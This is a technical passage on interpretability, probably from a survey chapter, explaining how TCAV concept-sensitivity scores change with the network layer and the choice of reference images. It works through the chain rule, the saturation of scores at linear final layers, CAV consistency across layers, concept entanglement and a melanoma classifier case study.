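Adding reference pictures brings a CAV closer to its limit at one layer, but each layer has its own limit. Changing the layer replaces both the activations and the gradients, so it is a different test of the same concept and class.

The chain rule connects the two tests. Let $F$ be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer, so that activations $a$ at the earlier layer become $F(a)$ at the later one. Let $u$ be the CAV at the earlier layer and $v$ the CAV at the later one, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ compute the class logit from each layer's activations. The concept sensitivity at the earlier layer is then

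$$\nabla h_1(a)\cdot u=\nabla h_2(F(a))\cdot J_F(a)\,u ,$$

where the matrix $J_F(a)$ holds the slopes of $F$ at $a$. A small step along $u$ therefore arrives at the later layer as a step along $J_F(a)\,u$. This direction generally differs from one photograph to the next, whereas TCAV at the later layer uses the same $v$ for all of them.

A small example shows how much two correct scores can differ. Suppose the earlier layer has a stripe activation $p$ and a grass activation $q$. The next layer keeps $q$ but passes on only the part of $p$ above 1, so $F(p,q)=(\max(0,p-1),\,q)$. The zebra logit is $3\max(0,p-1)-2q$. To exclude sampling noise, let every concept picture have $(p,q)=(2,1)$ and every reference picture have $(p,q)=(0,0)$.

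At the later layer the concept pictures have activations (1, 1) and the reference pictures (0, 0), so the difference-of-means CAV is (1, 1). The gradient is (3, −2) for every zebra, so the sensitivity is always 1 and the TCAV score is 1. At the earlier layer the CAV is (2, 1). A zebra with $p$ above 1 has gradient (3, −2) and sensitivity 4. A zebra with $p$ below 1 has gradient (0, −2) and sensitivity −2, because a small increase leaves its weak stripe signal below the threshold while the extra grass still lowers the logit. If three zebras in ten have $p$ above 1, the score is 0.3, and using more reference pictures would not close the gap with the later layer's score of 1.

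### When only a linear map remains

The later layer in this example could only have given a score of 0 or 1. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove this for any layer from which the network computes the logit linearly. If

$$h_{l,k}(a)=w_k\cdot a+b_k ,$$

then the gradient is $w_k$ whatever the activations are, and every input has the same sensitivity, $w_k\cdot v_C^l$. Either all the inputs vote yes or none do, so one run gives a score of 1 if $w_k\cdot v_C^l$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

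Many image classifiers end in linear steps. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the last block produces a grid of activations. The network averages each kind of activation over the grid and multiplies the averages by a set of weights, and both steps are linear. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) excludes layers followed only by linear steps from its experiments, because TCAV depends on sensitivities that vary between inputs. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) includes them. Every TCAV run at the last layers of its two convolutional architectures gave a score of exactly 0 or 1, and 95.8% of the scores obtained from Captum with its default settings were also exactly 0 or 1.

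A multi-run score at such a layer can still be 0.7, but it now means that 70% of the reference sets gave a CAV less than 90 degrees from $w_k$. The zebra photographs no longer enter the calculation, so the score doesn't measure the fraction of them in which the model responds to stripes, and collecting more of them doesn't change the score's variance.

An experiment by Aslam and colleagues on CelebA, a dataset of labelled celebrity faces, shows this effect. They trained networks to tell blond from non-blond hair and tested the concept "necktie". About 99.35% of the blond people in the dataset wear no tie, so a network might well learn that a tie counts towards "not blond". At the last block of Inception v3 before pooling, 30 support vector machine fits gave a mean score of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507, which is what sixteen ones and fourteen zeros would give. After the pooling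 step, the mean was 1.000 with no spread.

The network only takes averages between the two layers, so the change from no consistent influence to a perfect score must come from the fits, which are much less stable in the larger space before pooling. When Aslam and colleagues used the difference of means instead, both layers scored 1.000.

If two layers differ only by a linear map, $F(a)=Ma+b$, difference-of-means CAVs computed from the same pictures give the same TCAV score at both layers. The mean concept activation minus the mean reference activation at the later layer is $M$ times the same difference at the earlier layer, so $v=Mu$, where $u$ is the earlier layer's CAV and $v$ is the later layer's. By the chain rule, every input then has the same sensitivity at both layers. Support vector machines and penalised logistic regression may give different scores at the two layers, because their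 margins and penalties depend on distances that the linear map changes.

### Why CAVs at two layers cannot match exactly

Most of a network isn't linear. Nicolson and colleagues ask whether CAVs at two layers could nevertheless have the same effect, and they call $u$ and $v$ consistent if

$$F(a+u)=F(a)+v\qquad\text{for every } a .$$

Adding $u$ at the earlier layer and letting the network continue would then produce the same activations as adding $v$ at the later layer.

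Their proof starts from the fact that $v$ is a constant. Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ gives $F'(a+u)=F'(a)$, so the slopes of $F$ repeat whenever the activations move by $u$. They split the slopes into an average over one period, $M$, and a remainder that integrates to zero over the period. Integrating gives

$$F(a)=g(a)+Ma+b,\qquad g(a+u)=g(a).$$

$F$ must therefore be a linear map plus a function that is periodic along the CAV. Substituting this into the definition gives $v=Mu$, so $Mu$ can't be zero because a CAV can't be the zero vector.

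The result also follows without calculus. Let $M$ be any matrix with $Mu=v$, and let $g(a)=F(a)-Ma$. Then $g(a+u)=F(a)+v-Ma-v=g(a)$, so $g$ is periodic along $u$. The converse follows by a single substitution.

A purely linear $F$ meets the condition, because a constant counts as periodic. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), the standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero, does not. If a single activation increases by 1, the ReLU's output rises by 1 when the activation starts at 2, by 0.5 when it starts at −0.5, and not at all when it starts at −3, so no single $v$ fits all three cases. The sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$ also fails, since the effect of a step depends on where the step starts. A network could in principle approximate a periodic function, but its period would have to coincide with the CAV, which Nicolson and colleagues consider unlikely.

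The condition is stricter for the infinitesimal steps that TCAV uses. For $u$ and $v$ to match at every step length, $g$ must be constant along $u$, which makes $F$ linear in that direction. However, the definition covers every possible activation vector, and the activations of real photographs occupy only part of that space. If these activations all lie on the same side of every ReLU threshold that matters for the step, $F$ acts on them as a linear map and the two CAVs can match.

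The TCAV score depends only on the signs of dot products, so $J_F(a)\,u$ and $v$ may point in quite different directions and still produce the same score. The theorem rules out an exact match between layers, but it doesn't show how often an analyst would reach a different conclusion.

### Measuring the mismatch

To see how far real CAVs are from consistency, Nicolson and colleagues measure

$$\epsilon=\big\lVert F(a+u)-(F(a)+v)\big\rVert ,$$

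which they call the consistency error. They scale each step to 1% of the average length of the activation vectors at its layer, which keeps the shifted activations close to real ones. One of their experiments uses the concept "striped" near the end of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They hold $u$ fixed as an ordinary "striped" CAV and try several choices of $v$:

- an ordinary "striped" CAV at the later layer, fitted with a different reference set;
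- an optimised vector, which gradient descent adjusts to make the error as small as possible;
- a projected vector, $F(u)$, from running the earlier CAV itself through the intervening layers;
- a CAV fitted to two random sets of pictures, or simply a random direction.

The optimised vector has the lowest error, but it isn't zero. The search reaches almost the same error from different starting points, so it has probably found the minimum. Varying the length of the later step between zero and 2% doesn't substantially change the minimum either.

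This comparison is the most informative because it doesn't depend on how well the later CAV was fitted. With a squared error, the best possible $v$ is the average of $F(a+u)-F(a)$ over the inputs. The remaining error measures how much this change varies from one photograph to another, so a better classifier or a larger reference set can't remove it.

The ordinary CAV does worse than the optimised vector but better than the random ones, so "striped" CAVs at different layers are related, though not as closely as they could be. The projected vector has a nonzero error, which shows that adding two vectors before the intervening layers gives a different result from adding them afterwards. That test is very strict, since even a linear map with a constant term $b$ would fail it.

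The consistency error treats all activations at the later layer alike, including any that don't affect the class in question, so only the TCAV scores show whether the mismatch matters for a conclusion.

### Contradictory scores where the concept is easy to detect

Nobody knows the correct TCAV score for natural photographs. Nicolson and colleagues therefore built Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each image contains four objects that vary in colour, shape and texture. The classes are combinations of these properties, such as "striped squares" or "solid red squares", and an image can belong to several classes. A network has to use the concepts correctly to classify the images accurately, and their small convolutional network reached 99.98% validation accuracy.

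For the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score for "cross" was above the null score at the fourth of the network's six convolutional layers and below it at the fifth. CAV accuracy for shapes was above 93% at every layer tested, so neither result comes from a failure to detect crosses. Given how the dataset was built, a cross should count against "solid red squares" or make no difference. The fifth-layer score fits this expectation, but an analyst with a real network would not have a known answer to check the scores against.

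The concept "striped" in ResNet-50 shows a different pattern. CAV accuracy was above 96% at all the layers tested. For the classes "tiger" and "leopard", TCAV scores gave no sign of sensitivity to stripes at the earlier layers, then jumped in the second-to-last block. An analyst who tested only that block would report that stripes count towards "leopard", even though leopards have spots.

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that CAVs at different layers capture different components of a concept. They support this with DeepDream, which they use to gradually change a noise image so that the dot product between its activations and a CAV increases. For "car", the images from earlier layers contain box-like forms that aren't recognisable as cars, while those from later layers contain whole sections of cars. This evidence depends on visual judgement, but it fits the accuracy figures, since box shapes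 and car parts can both separate pictures of cars from random pictures, even if the rest of the network uses them differently.

Part of the jump may also occur because only one block, the pooling and the final weights remain after the second-to-last block. If the gradient through that last block varies little between photographs, the directional derivatives for the tiger photographs increasingly share the same sign, and the score moves towards 0 or 1, as it must at the very end of the network. A weak but uniform effect can then produce a score near 1, so the jump alone doesn't show that the network relies more on stripes at that depth.

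### How often layers disagree

Striking examples don't show how common the problem is. For that, Nicolson and colleagues define a layer consistency score. For one concept and one class, they take the layers with significant TCAV scores and count how many lie above the null score, which is the mean score of CAVs fitted to random pictures at the same layer:

$$S=\left|\,2\left(\frac{\text{layers above the null score}}{L}-\frac12\right)\right| ,$$

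where $L$ is the number of layers. If four of five layers are above the null score, the result is $|2(0.8-0.5)|=0.6$. The score is 1 when all the layers fall on the same side and 0 when they split evenly.

The score can be zero only if the layers split evenly, which requires an even number of them. With an odd number $L$, the lowest possible score is $1/L$. For five layers, that is 0.2, from a split of three against two. The share of scores at exactly zero therefore depends partly on how many layers counted. The score also ignores how far each layer is from the null score of 0.5, so layers with TCAV scores of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same.

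| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Network | small convolutional network | ResNet-50 |
| Combinations of class and concept | 690 | 96 |
| Mean layer consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Scores of 0.5 or lower | 23% | 14% |
| Scores of exactly 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

The ImageNet figures cover eight layers in the later part of the network, with 30 CAVs per concept at each layer. With eight significant layers, a score of 0.5 means that two of them point the opposite way from the other six. If a coin toss decided each layer's direction, the mean score would be 0.27 and 27% of the scores would be zero. The layers agree far more often than that, but some agreement is expected because neighbouring layers share most of their remaining computation and the same concept pictures. For an analyst who tests a single layer, the 14% is the more useful number. The rate for ImageNet comes from one network,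 six classes and sixteen concepts, and the experiment didn't cover the early layers.

Aslam and colleagues instead measure the size of the disagreement. They take the absolute difference between the score at each layer and the score after pooling, average it over all combinations of class and concept, and subtract the result from 1. The table gives their agreement scores for ResNet-50, with the difference of means first and the support vector machine second. The synthetic dataset, SCDB, contains geometric shapes, and the ImageNet tests concern stripes in zebras, tigers and other animals.

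| Block | CelebA | SCDB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last before pooling | 1.000 / 0.913 | 0.955 / 0.833 | 1.000 / 0.950 |
| One earlier | 1.000 / 0.944 | 0.906 / 0.646 | 0.662 / 0.932 |
| Two earlier | 1.000 / 0.962 | 0.804 / 0.619 | 0.631 / 0.795 |
| Three earlier | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.783 / 0.567 | 0.352 / 0.540 |
| Four earlier | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.650 / 0.595 | 0.244 / 0.443 |

The near-perfect values for the difference of means in the first row carry no information about the network, because there is only a linear map between that block and the pooled layer. In the ImageNet column, which matters most, an agreement of 0.244 means that the scores differ by 0.756 on average. Two scores on the same side of the neutral score, 0.5, can differ by at most 0.5, so for some of these animals the two layers' scores must fall on opposite sides. The support vector machine's average difference of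 0.557 leads to the same conclusion. This agrees with the late jump that Nicolson and colleagues found for the same concept in the same architecture.

Aslam and colleagues conclude from all their datasets together that agreement mostly stays above 0.75 for four layers before pooling. They recommend computing the score at the pooled layer and using it for the whole final part of the network, which saves a lot of computation. For ImageNet, they advise switching to the support vector machine because it gives higher agreement. But high agreement doesn't show that a fitting method has found the better direction, and even with the support vector machine, agreement drops to 0.540 three blocks before the last.

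Agreement can also be low at a layer close to the output. In DenseNet-121, the difference-of-means scores on CelebA have an agreement of 0.200 at the last layer before pooling and 0.999 one layer further back. The network applies a normalisation and a ReLU just before it pools, so its last step isn't linear.

### Transformers and language models

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. The results for transformers, which current language models and many newer image models use, are fewer and less direct.

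Aslam and colleagues tested the language model RoBERTa on recognising toxic comments, with the concepts "insult", "obscene" and "neutral". With the difference of means, the scores at five successive layers agreed perfectly with the score just before the final linear step. Since that score can only be 0 or 1 in each run, perfect agreement means every earlier layer was saturated too. With the support vector machine, agreement ranged from 0.440 to 0.697. Three concepts on one task don't support a general claim about language models.

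*ConEx* (2026) uses CAVs to mark the parts of an image that matter for a prediction, and reports that the choice of layer has a greater effect in a vision transformer than in a ResNet. On one of its quality measures, the transformer scores 0.49 at its first layer, 0.54 in the middle and 0.40 at the end, while the ResNet stays between 0.63 and 0.68. Part of this contrast may come from the range of layers tested, which runs from the first to the last in the transformer but covers only the last three in the ResNet.

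Rahman and colleagues tested TCAV on classifiers they had trained to detect a single visual feature of skin lesions, so they knew which concept should score highest. TCAV identified that concept in 11 of 12 ResNet-50 classifiers and in none of the four vision transformers. The researchers attribute part of TCAV's weak performance to the linear last step, but describe that problem only in the convolutional networks, so the failure on transformers remains unexplained.

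In language models, researchers more often study concept vectors by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs and observing how the output changes. A concept sensitivity is the effect of a very small amount of steering on one logit, so these experiments are relevant to what a CAV does at each layer, even though they don't report TCAV scores.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a logistic regression detects the concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer from 0 to 25, yet steering at the early layers doesn't change the output at all. A CAV can therefore be accurate at a layer where it has no influence on the model's answer. In the three multimodal models covered by *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), the layer where a classifier detects the concept best lies anywhere from 29% to 100% of the way through the model, while the layer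 where steering works best lies between 48% and 74%. In one of these models, MiniCPM, detection peaks at layer 10 and steering at layer 19, so testing the layer with the highest CAV accuracy would miss the largest steering effect by nine layers.

The best direction also depends on what it is used for. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared 60 combinations of layer, model and concept in three language models. In 59 of them, the direction that detected the concept best differed from the one that steered the model best. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of means, but the exact best direction varied with the layer.

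The activation spaces of a transformer's blocks are not interchangeable, even though their vectors have the same length and a vector fitted at one block can be applied at another. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier trained on early activations to predict whether a model would answer correctly. On late activations, it was wrong more than half the time. If the late layers had merely lost the information, the classifier should have done about as well as guessing. Its worse performance suggests that the direction may have partly reversed, though a shift in the overall distribution of the activations could also contribute.

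Later layers can also cancel a change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering one layer had a measurable effect at that layer, but the effect disappeared within a few layers. Steering a range of layers did affect the output. In such a case, TCAV at a single layer can give a neutral score even though changing the concept at several layers together would affect the output.

### Reporting several layers or building one vector

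Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting CAVs at several layers and interpreting each score as applying to its own layer. When the scores agree, several related tests support the conclusion. When they conflict, as they did for rulers in photographs of skin lesions, the analyst has no grounds for a general claim about the network. If a score changes while CAV accuracy stays high, the likely cause is a change in the CAV's direction or in how the remaining layers use it.

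He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, take the opposite view, that disagreement between layers is a defect to correct. They combine the CAVs from all the layers into one global vector in three stages:

1. For each layer, they train an autoencoder, a pair of small networks of which one compresses the layer's CAVs to a common length and the other reconstructs them.
2. They train another network to bring the compressed CAVs for the same concept at different layers closer together, and to push them away from CAVs fitted to random pictures.
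3. A network with an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each layer, merges the aligned vectors into one.

To compute a score at a given layer, the method converts the global vector back into that layer's space with the second half of the layer's autoencoder, then runs TCAV as usual. The last stage minimises a weighted sum of the variance of the TCAV scores across layers and a consistency loss, which grows as the reconstructed vectors turn away from the aligned CAVs they replace. In the main experiments, the variance has three times the weight of the consistency loss.

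He and colleagues tested three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, with 50 pictures per concept and ten random reference sets of 50 pictures each. The table shows some results for the class "zebra". The spread is the standard deviation of the scores across layers.

| Network | Concept | Mean, TCAV | Mean, GCAV | Spread, TCAV | Spread, GCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | striped | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
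| GoogLeNet | zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| GoogLeNet | dotted | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |
| ResNet50V2 | striped | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| ResNet50V2 | zigzagged | 0.578 | 0.597 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| MobileNetV2 | striped | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.145 | 0.017 |
| MobileNetV2 | zigzagged | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.095 | 0.031 |

The spread across layers falls in every row, by a factor of four to eleven in GoogLeNet. But the method directly minimises the variance across layers, so a smaller spread mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The spread would fall in the same way whether the layers originally disagreed because of poor fits or because of real differences between them.

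The zebra example at the start of this section shows how easily the scores from two layers can be made to agree. The earlier layer had the CAV (2, 1) and a score of 0.3, and the later layer had a score of 1. Replacing the earlier CAV with (2, −1) gives every zebra a positive sensitivity, so both layers now score 1. But the new vector points away from grass, even though the concept pictures contain more grass than the reference pictures. The scores agree because the vector no longer represents the difference between the two sets.

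The consistency loss is meant to limit such changes. When He and colleagues removed it in an experiment, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 at every layer. Scores can therefore have low variance even when the vector carries no information about the concept.

The weights in the training objectives also affect the score. For "striped" and "zebra" in GoogLeNet, with the same network and pictures each time, the mean score is 0.699 with the standard settings. It rises to 0.841 when the variance and the consistency loss have equal weight in the last stage, and falls to 0.510 when He and colleagues give the alignment term in the second stage three times the weight of that stage's consistency loss. Anyone who uses the method to avoid choosing a layer has to choose these weights instead, and that choice can determine whether stripes appear to matter.

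He and colleagues also claim that the global vector suppresses concepts that are irrelevant to the class, such as "zigzagged" for zebras. Suppression would be better evidence, because the training objective doesn't include the relevance of a concept. In GoogLeNet, the score for "zigzagged" falls to 0.503, well below "striped". In ResNet50V2, though, the two concepts have the same mean score, and in MobileNetV2 "zigzagged" still scores slightly higher.

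Their test with manipulated pictures is more favourable. They altered the "dotted" pictures so that at one layer of GoogLeNet the activations resembled those of striped pictures. The ordinary TCAV score for "dotted" at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the score from the global vector rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all the layers, the increases were 0.29 and 0.16. Combining layers therefore protects a score against interference at a single layer. A dataset like Elements could be used to test whether the combined score is also more accurate, because its construction determines which concepts each class depends on.

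## What changes when the kind of reference example changes

A CAV for "striped" points from the reference pictures towards the striped ones, so it picks up every difference between the two sets. If the striped pictures are close-ups of cloth and the references are landscapes, the vector also points from landscapes towards cloth. Adding more landscapes does not remove this unwanted part and only makes its estimate more precise.

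### What ends up in the vector

Suppose that each attribute of a picture, such as stripes, grass or a blurred background, adds its own fixed vector $d_k$ to the activations. If a share $p_k$ of the concept examples and a share $q_k$ of the reference examples have attribute $k$, the difference-of-means CAV is

$$v=\sum_k (p_k-q_k)\,d_k .$$

An attribute cancels out only if it is equally common in both sets. If every striped picture shows cloth but only 5% of the references do, the cloth direction has a weight of 0.95, about the same as the stripes. Real layers are not exactly additive, and a fitted classifier weights the attributes differently, but an analyst can still use the formula to decide what to look for.

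Nicolson and colleagues found that, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the CAVs most similar to the one for "sidewalk" included those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". The "hedge" CAV is similar because many of the hedge pictures also show a path or road, and random photographs show paths less often. Reference images with paths but no hedges would have reduced the part of the "hedge" vector that reflects paths.

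A picture's class is also an attribute. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), which proposes a variant of TCAV, suggests defining "red" by the 100 validation pictures with the strongest red channel, but requires the same number from each class. Without that rule, the set might contain many fire engines, and the CAV would point partly towards fire engines. According to the formula, balancing the concept set helps only if the reference set has the same mix of classes.

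### Concepts that occur together

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled when it also separates pictures that contain some other concept from pictures that don't. They studied this in three versions of Elements, their synthetic dataset of coloured shapes. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely. In the second, only triangles can be red, and in the third, all triangles are red and no other shape is.

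The cosine similarity of two CAVs is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first version and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar to each other as two "red" CAVs from different reference sets.

Entanglement also changed the scores. In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high at several layers for the class "striped triangles". When only triangles could be red, "red" scored high too, although the class does not depend on colour. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably did not rely on red.

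The formula explains the high score. Only triangles can be red, so every red concept picture consists of triangles. The random references contain a mixture of shapes, so the "red" CAV gets a triangle component. References made of green and blue triangles would have matched the concept pictures in shape. The third version has no green or blue triangles, so no reference set from that dataset could separate the colour from the shape.

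Random references can also make concepts look like opposites. The "red" CAVs pointed away from those for green and blue, which Nicolson and colleagues attribute to the network having learned that an object has only one colour. But subtracting the average over all colours produces the same pattern by itself. If $k$ colours are equally common, and their activation vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the resulting CAVs have a cosine similarity of $-1/(k-1)$, which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues did find weaker negative similarities in the larger version of Elements, which has six colours instead of three. A negative similarity is therefore poor evidence that the network itself represents two colours as opposites.

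### Random, concept-free and opposing references

Researchers define the reference set in different ways. Kim and colleagues use random photographs, and Wenkmann and Garreau describe random draws from the network's training set. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) defines the references as examples that don't contain the concept.

For a concept that is simply present or absent, the difference between these definitions can be harmless. Suppose the concept pictures are typical of the pictures in the source that show the concept, and a share $\pi$ of the source shows it. Let $\mu_1$ be the mean activation of pictures with the concept and $\mu_0$ that of pictures without it. A random reference set then has mean $\pi\mu_1+(1-\pi)\mu_0$, and the CAV is

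$$\mu_1-\big(\pi\mu_1+(1-\pi)\mu_0\big)=(1-\pi)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

This CAV points in the same direction as one computed from concept-free references but is shorter, so with very large sets both give the same TCAV score. With small sets, noise changes the direction of the shorter vector more. When 40% of the random references contain the concept ($\pi=0.4$), the analyst needs about 2.8 times as many random references to get the same ratio of signal to reference noise, if both kinds of reference vary equally.

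The equivalence no longer holds when the concept pictures come from a different source, as texture swatches do, or when the concept has more than two values. Pigment networks in skin lesions are an example of the second case. *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores* (Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues, 2025) describes them as grids of connected lines around lighter areas. A regular grid is "typical" and suggests a benign lesion, an uneven one is "atypical" and suggests melanoma, and some lesions have no network.

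A hypothetical layer has two activations, one for the presence of a pigment network and one for its regularity. The mean activations are (0, 0) for lesions without a network, (2, 1) for those with a typical network and (2, −1) for those with an atypical one. Each group makes up a third of all lesions. For one lesion, the gradient of the melanoma logit is (1, −1), so the logit rises with presence and falls with regularity.

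| References | "Typical" CAV | Sensitivity | "Atypical" CAV | Sensitivity | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lesions | (0.67, 1) | −0.33 | (0.67, −1) | 1.67 | −0.38 |
| Lesions without a network | (2, 1) | 1 | (2, −1) | 3 | 0.6 |
| Lesions with the other kind | (0, 2) | −2 | (0, −2) | 2 | −1 |

With network-free references, both typical and atypical pigment networks appear to count towards melanoma, because both vectors mostly represent having a network at all. When each kind is contrasted with the other instead, the presence of a network cancels out and only regularity remains. All six sensitivities are correct. Contrasting atypical networks with typical ones measures whether the classifier responds to irregularity, while using network-free references measures what a typical network adds to a lesion without one.

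Reference lesions labelled "absent" for the network may also differ from the concept examples in size, colour, camera or diagnosis. A reference set that lacked only the network would contain the same lesions with the network removed, or at least lesions matched on those four properties.

A relative CAV uses examples of an opposing concept as its reference set. Kim and colleagues introduced relative CAVs because related concepts, such as brown and black hair, often yield similar CAVs. Training a classifier to separate brown hair from black hair gives a vector, and an image's position along it shows which of the two the image resembles more. With several concepts, the reference set for each one contains the images of all the others.

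A relative score compares concepts with each other, so a low score may only mean that other concepts raise the class logit more. Suppose that, measured against random photographs, the sensitivities for one zebra photograph are 5 for stripes, 2 for mesh and 1 for dots, and all three raise the zebra logit. With relative difference-of-means CAVs and equal-sized sets, the sensitivities become 3.5, −1 and −2.5. These relative sensitivities always add up to zero, so at least one is zero or negative for every input. With only two concepts, one CAV is the exact reverse of the other, and the two scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero.

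Kim and colleagues also applied relative CAVs to their retinopathy model. A type of aneurysm scored relatively high for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with a more severe one. This is consistent with the model often grading mild cases as moderate. The comparison helps identify which sign the model overweights, but it doesn't measure how much any sign matters compared with a healthy retina.

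In *ConEx*, the references for one concept are image segments that show the other concepts found for the same class. The CAV for a wheel therefore depends on which other concepts were found, and adding a concept can change all the other CAVs.

The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* also describes averaging the activations of the concept examples alone, without references. This removes the random draw, but it amounts to a difference of means with the reference mean set to zero, so each vector keeps whatever all photographs share. After a ReLU no activation is negative, so any two such vectors have a cosine similarity of zero or more. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, warn that someone could exploit the dependence on references by choosing them to change a score.

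### Two datasets, two vectors for the same word

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues made an early measurement of how much the choice of data matters. They fitted CAVs for 32 concepts in a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with the labelled collection ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images).

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well each CAV detects its concept. It is the probability, given here as a percentage, that a picture with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 50. The table shows five concepts chosen at random.

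| Concept | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs | AUC with Pascal | AUC with ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.024 | 82.8 | 92.6 |
| Bag | 0.006 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Pole | 0.059 | 79.3 | 89.0 |
| Box | 0.086 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Ceiling | 0.267 | 93.0 | 96.6 |
| **Mean of all 32** | **0.087** | **88.1** | **92.0** |

A mean similarity of 0.087 (the paper's text gives 0.078) corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees. Two CAVs can therefore both detect a concept well and still be almost perpendicular, so a CAV's high accuracy doesn't show that it is the network's only direction for "rock".

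Not all of this gap comes from the datasets, since two CAVs from different samples of one dataset would not match exactly either. Nor does the study isolate the reference set, because the concept examples changed along with it. For the difference of means, with $\bar x$ for the concept mean and $\bar z$ for the reference mean in each dataset,

$$v_{\text{ADE}}-v_{\text{Pascal}}=(\bar x_{\text{ADE}}-\bar x_{\text{Pascal}})-(\bar z_{\text{ADE}}-\bar z_{\text{Pascal}}),$$

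and the cosine similarities cannot separate the two brackets. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is a difference in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

Pairing ADE20k rocks with Pascal references would confound the test, because the CAV would also reflect the differences in style and framing between the two collections. A better experiment would keep the rocks and vary the references within one collection, for instance between indoor and outdoor scenes. The study compares vectors rather than TCAV scores and covers only one network, so it doesn't show how often changing the references would change a conclusion about a class.

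Other explanation methods have the same weakness. When Ramaswamy and colleagues used the two collections to label what individual neurons respond to, 60 of 123 neurons got very different labels. One was labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. They advise choosing data similar to the network's training data.

### A melanoma classifier

A medical case from Nicolson and colleagues shows that this advice is not enough when the concept is subtle. They based it on a 2023 study of skin-cancer diagnosis by Yan and colleagues, who fitted CAVs at a single layer and did not clearly specify their reference sets. The images from that study are not public, so Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned their own classifier, a ResNet-50, to recognise melanoma in ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. It reached an AUC of 0.91 on validation images (0.5 is chance).

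The concepts came from derm7pt, a set of lesion photographs in which experts have labelled 12 clinical concepts. Many come in pairs, such as regular and irregular streaks, with "absent" as the third label. Nicolson and colleagues added three possible confounders, meaning features of the photograph that the classifier might wrongly rely on:

- dark corners, where a circular aperture leaves the corners of the image black;
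- dark borders, where the image contains blacked-out rectangles;
- a ruler in the picture.

They used 70 pictures per concept and 30 random seeds for the reference set, which gave 30 CAVs per concept.

With random references, the CAVs for the medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate, where chance is 50%. Random lesions that also show the concept explain only part of this low accuracy. If a share $\pi$ of the references shows the concept, a perfect detector labels them all as concept examples, so its accuracy on equal-sized sets is at most $1-\pi/2$. For that limit to be 65%, 70% of random lesions would have to show the concept. Regular and irregular streaks can't both be that common, because no lesion has both labels.

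Nicolson and colleagues then switched to references labelled "absent" for the concept. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, still well below the 80% to 90% for the confounders, a gap they attribute to the confounders being simpler. The rise doesn't show that the new vectors represent the concepts better, because the test references changed together with the training references, which made the classification task easier.

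Many of the TCAV scores for medical concepts agreed across layers, whichever kind of reference example was used. Atypical and irregular features scored high for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect, and the scores for the confounders were often not significant. From these scores alone, an analyst could have reported that the classifier uses much the same features as a doctor.

The similarities between the CAVs undermine that report. With "absent" references, the most similar CAVs were often those for concepts with opposite meanings. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with all the others. This pattern disappeared with random references. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the opposites were similar because they shared a reference set.

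The pigment-network example shows how this can happen. Subtracting the same feature-free mean from both kinds of pigment network leaves each vector with a component for having a network at all. This shared component need not be large, since the similarity between the vectors is only 0.11 (an angle of 84 degrees). But a high score for "irregular" can come from the presence of a network rather than its irregularity, in which case the vector's label is misleading.

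Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can produce meaningful scores. The CAVs trained with random references barely detect their concepts, and those trained with "absent" references don't represent the concepts they are labeled with.

### Why agreement did not rescue the scores

There can be good reason to discard scores even when they agree across many layers and two kinds of reference, because all these tests used the same concept pictures. Anything unusual about those pictures affects every test, so the agreement shows that the result is repeatable but not whether it comes from a real effect or a bias.

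Diagnosis is a likely source of such a bias here. Irregular streaks are more common in melanomas, and the later layers of an accurate classifier separate melanomas from benign lesions. Suppose that 60% of the pictures with irregular streaks show melanomas, compared with 30% of the random references and 20% of the "absent" ones. The "melanoma" direction then enters the CAV with a weight of 0.3 when the references are random and 0.4 when they are "absent" examples. A step along either vector would probably raise the melanoma logit even if the classifier ignored streaks.

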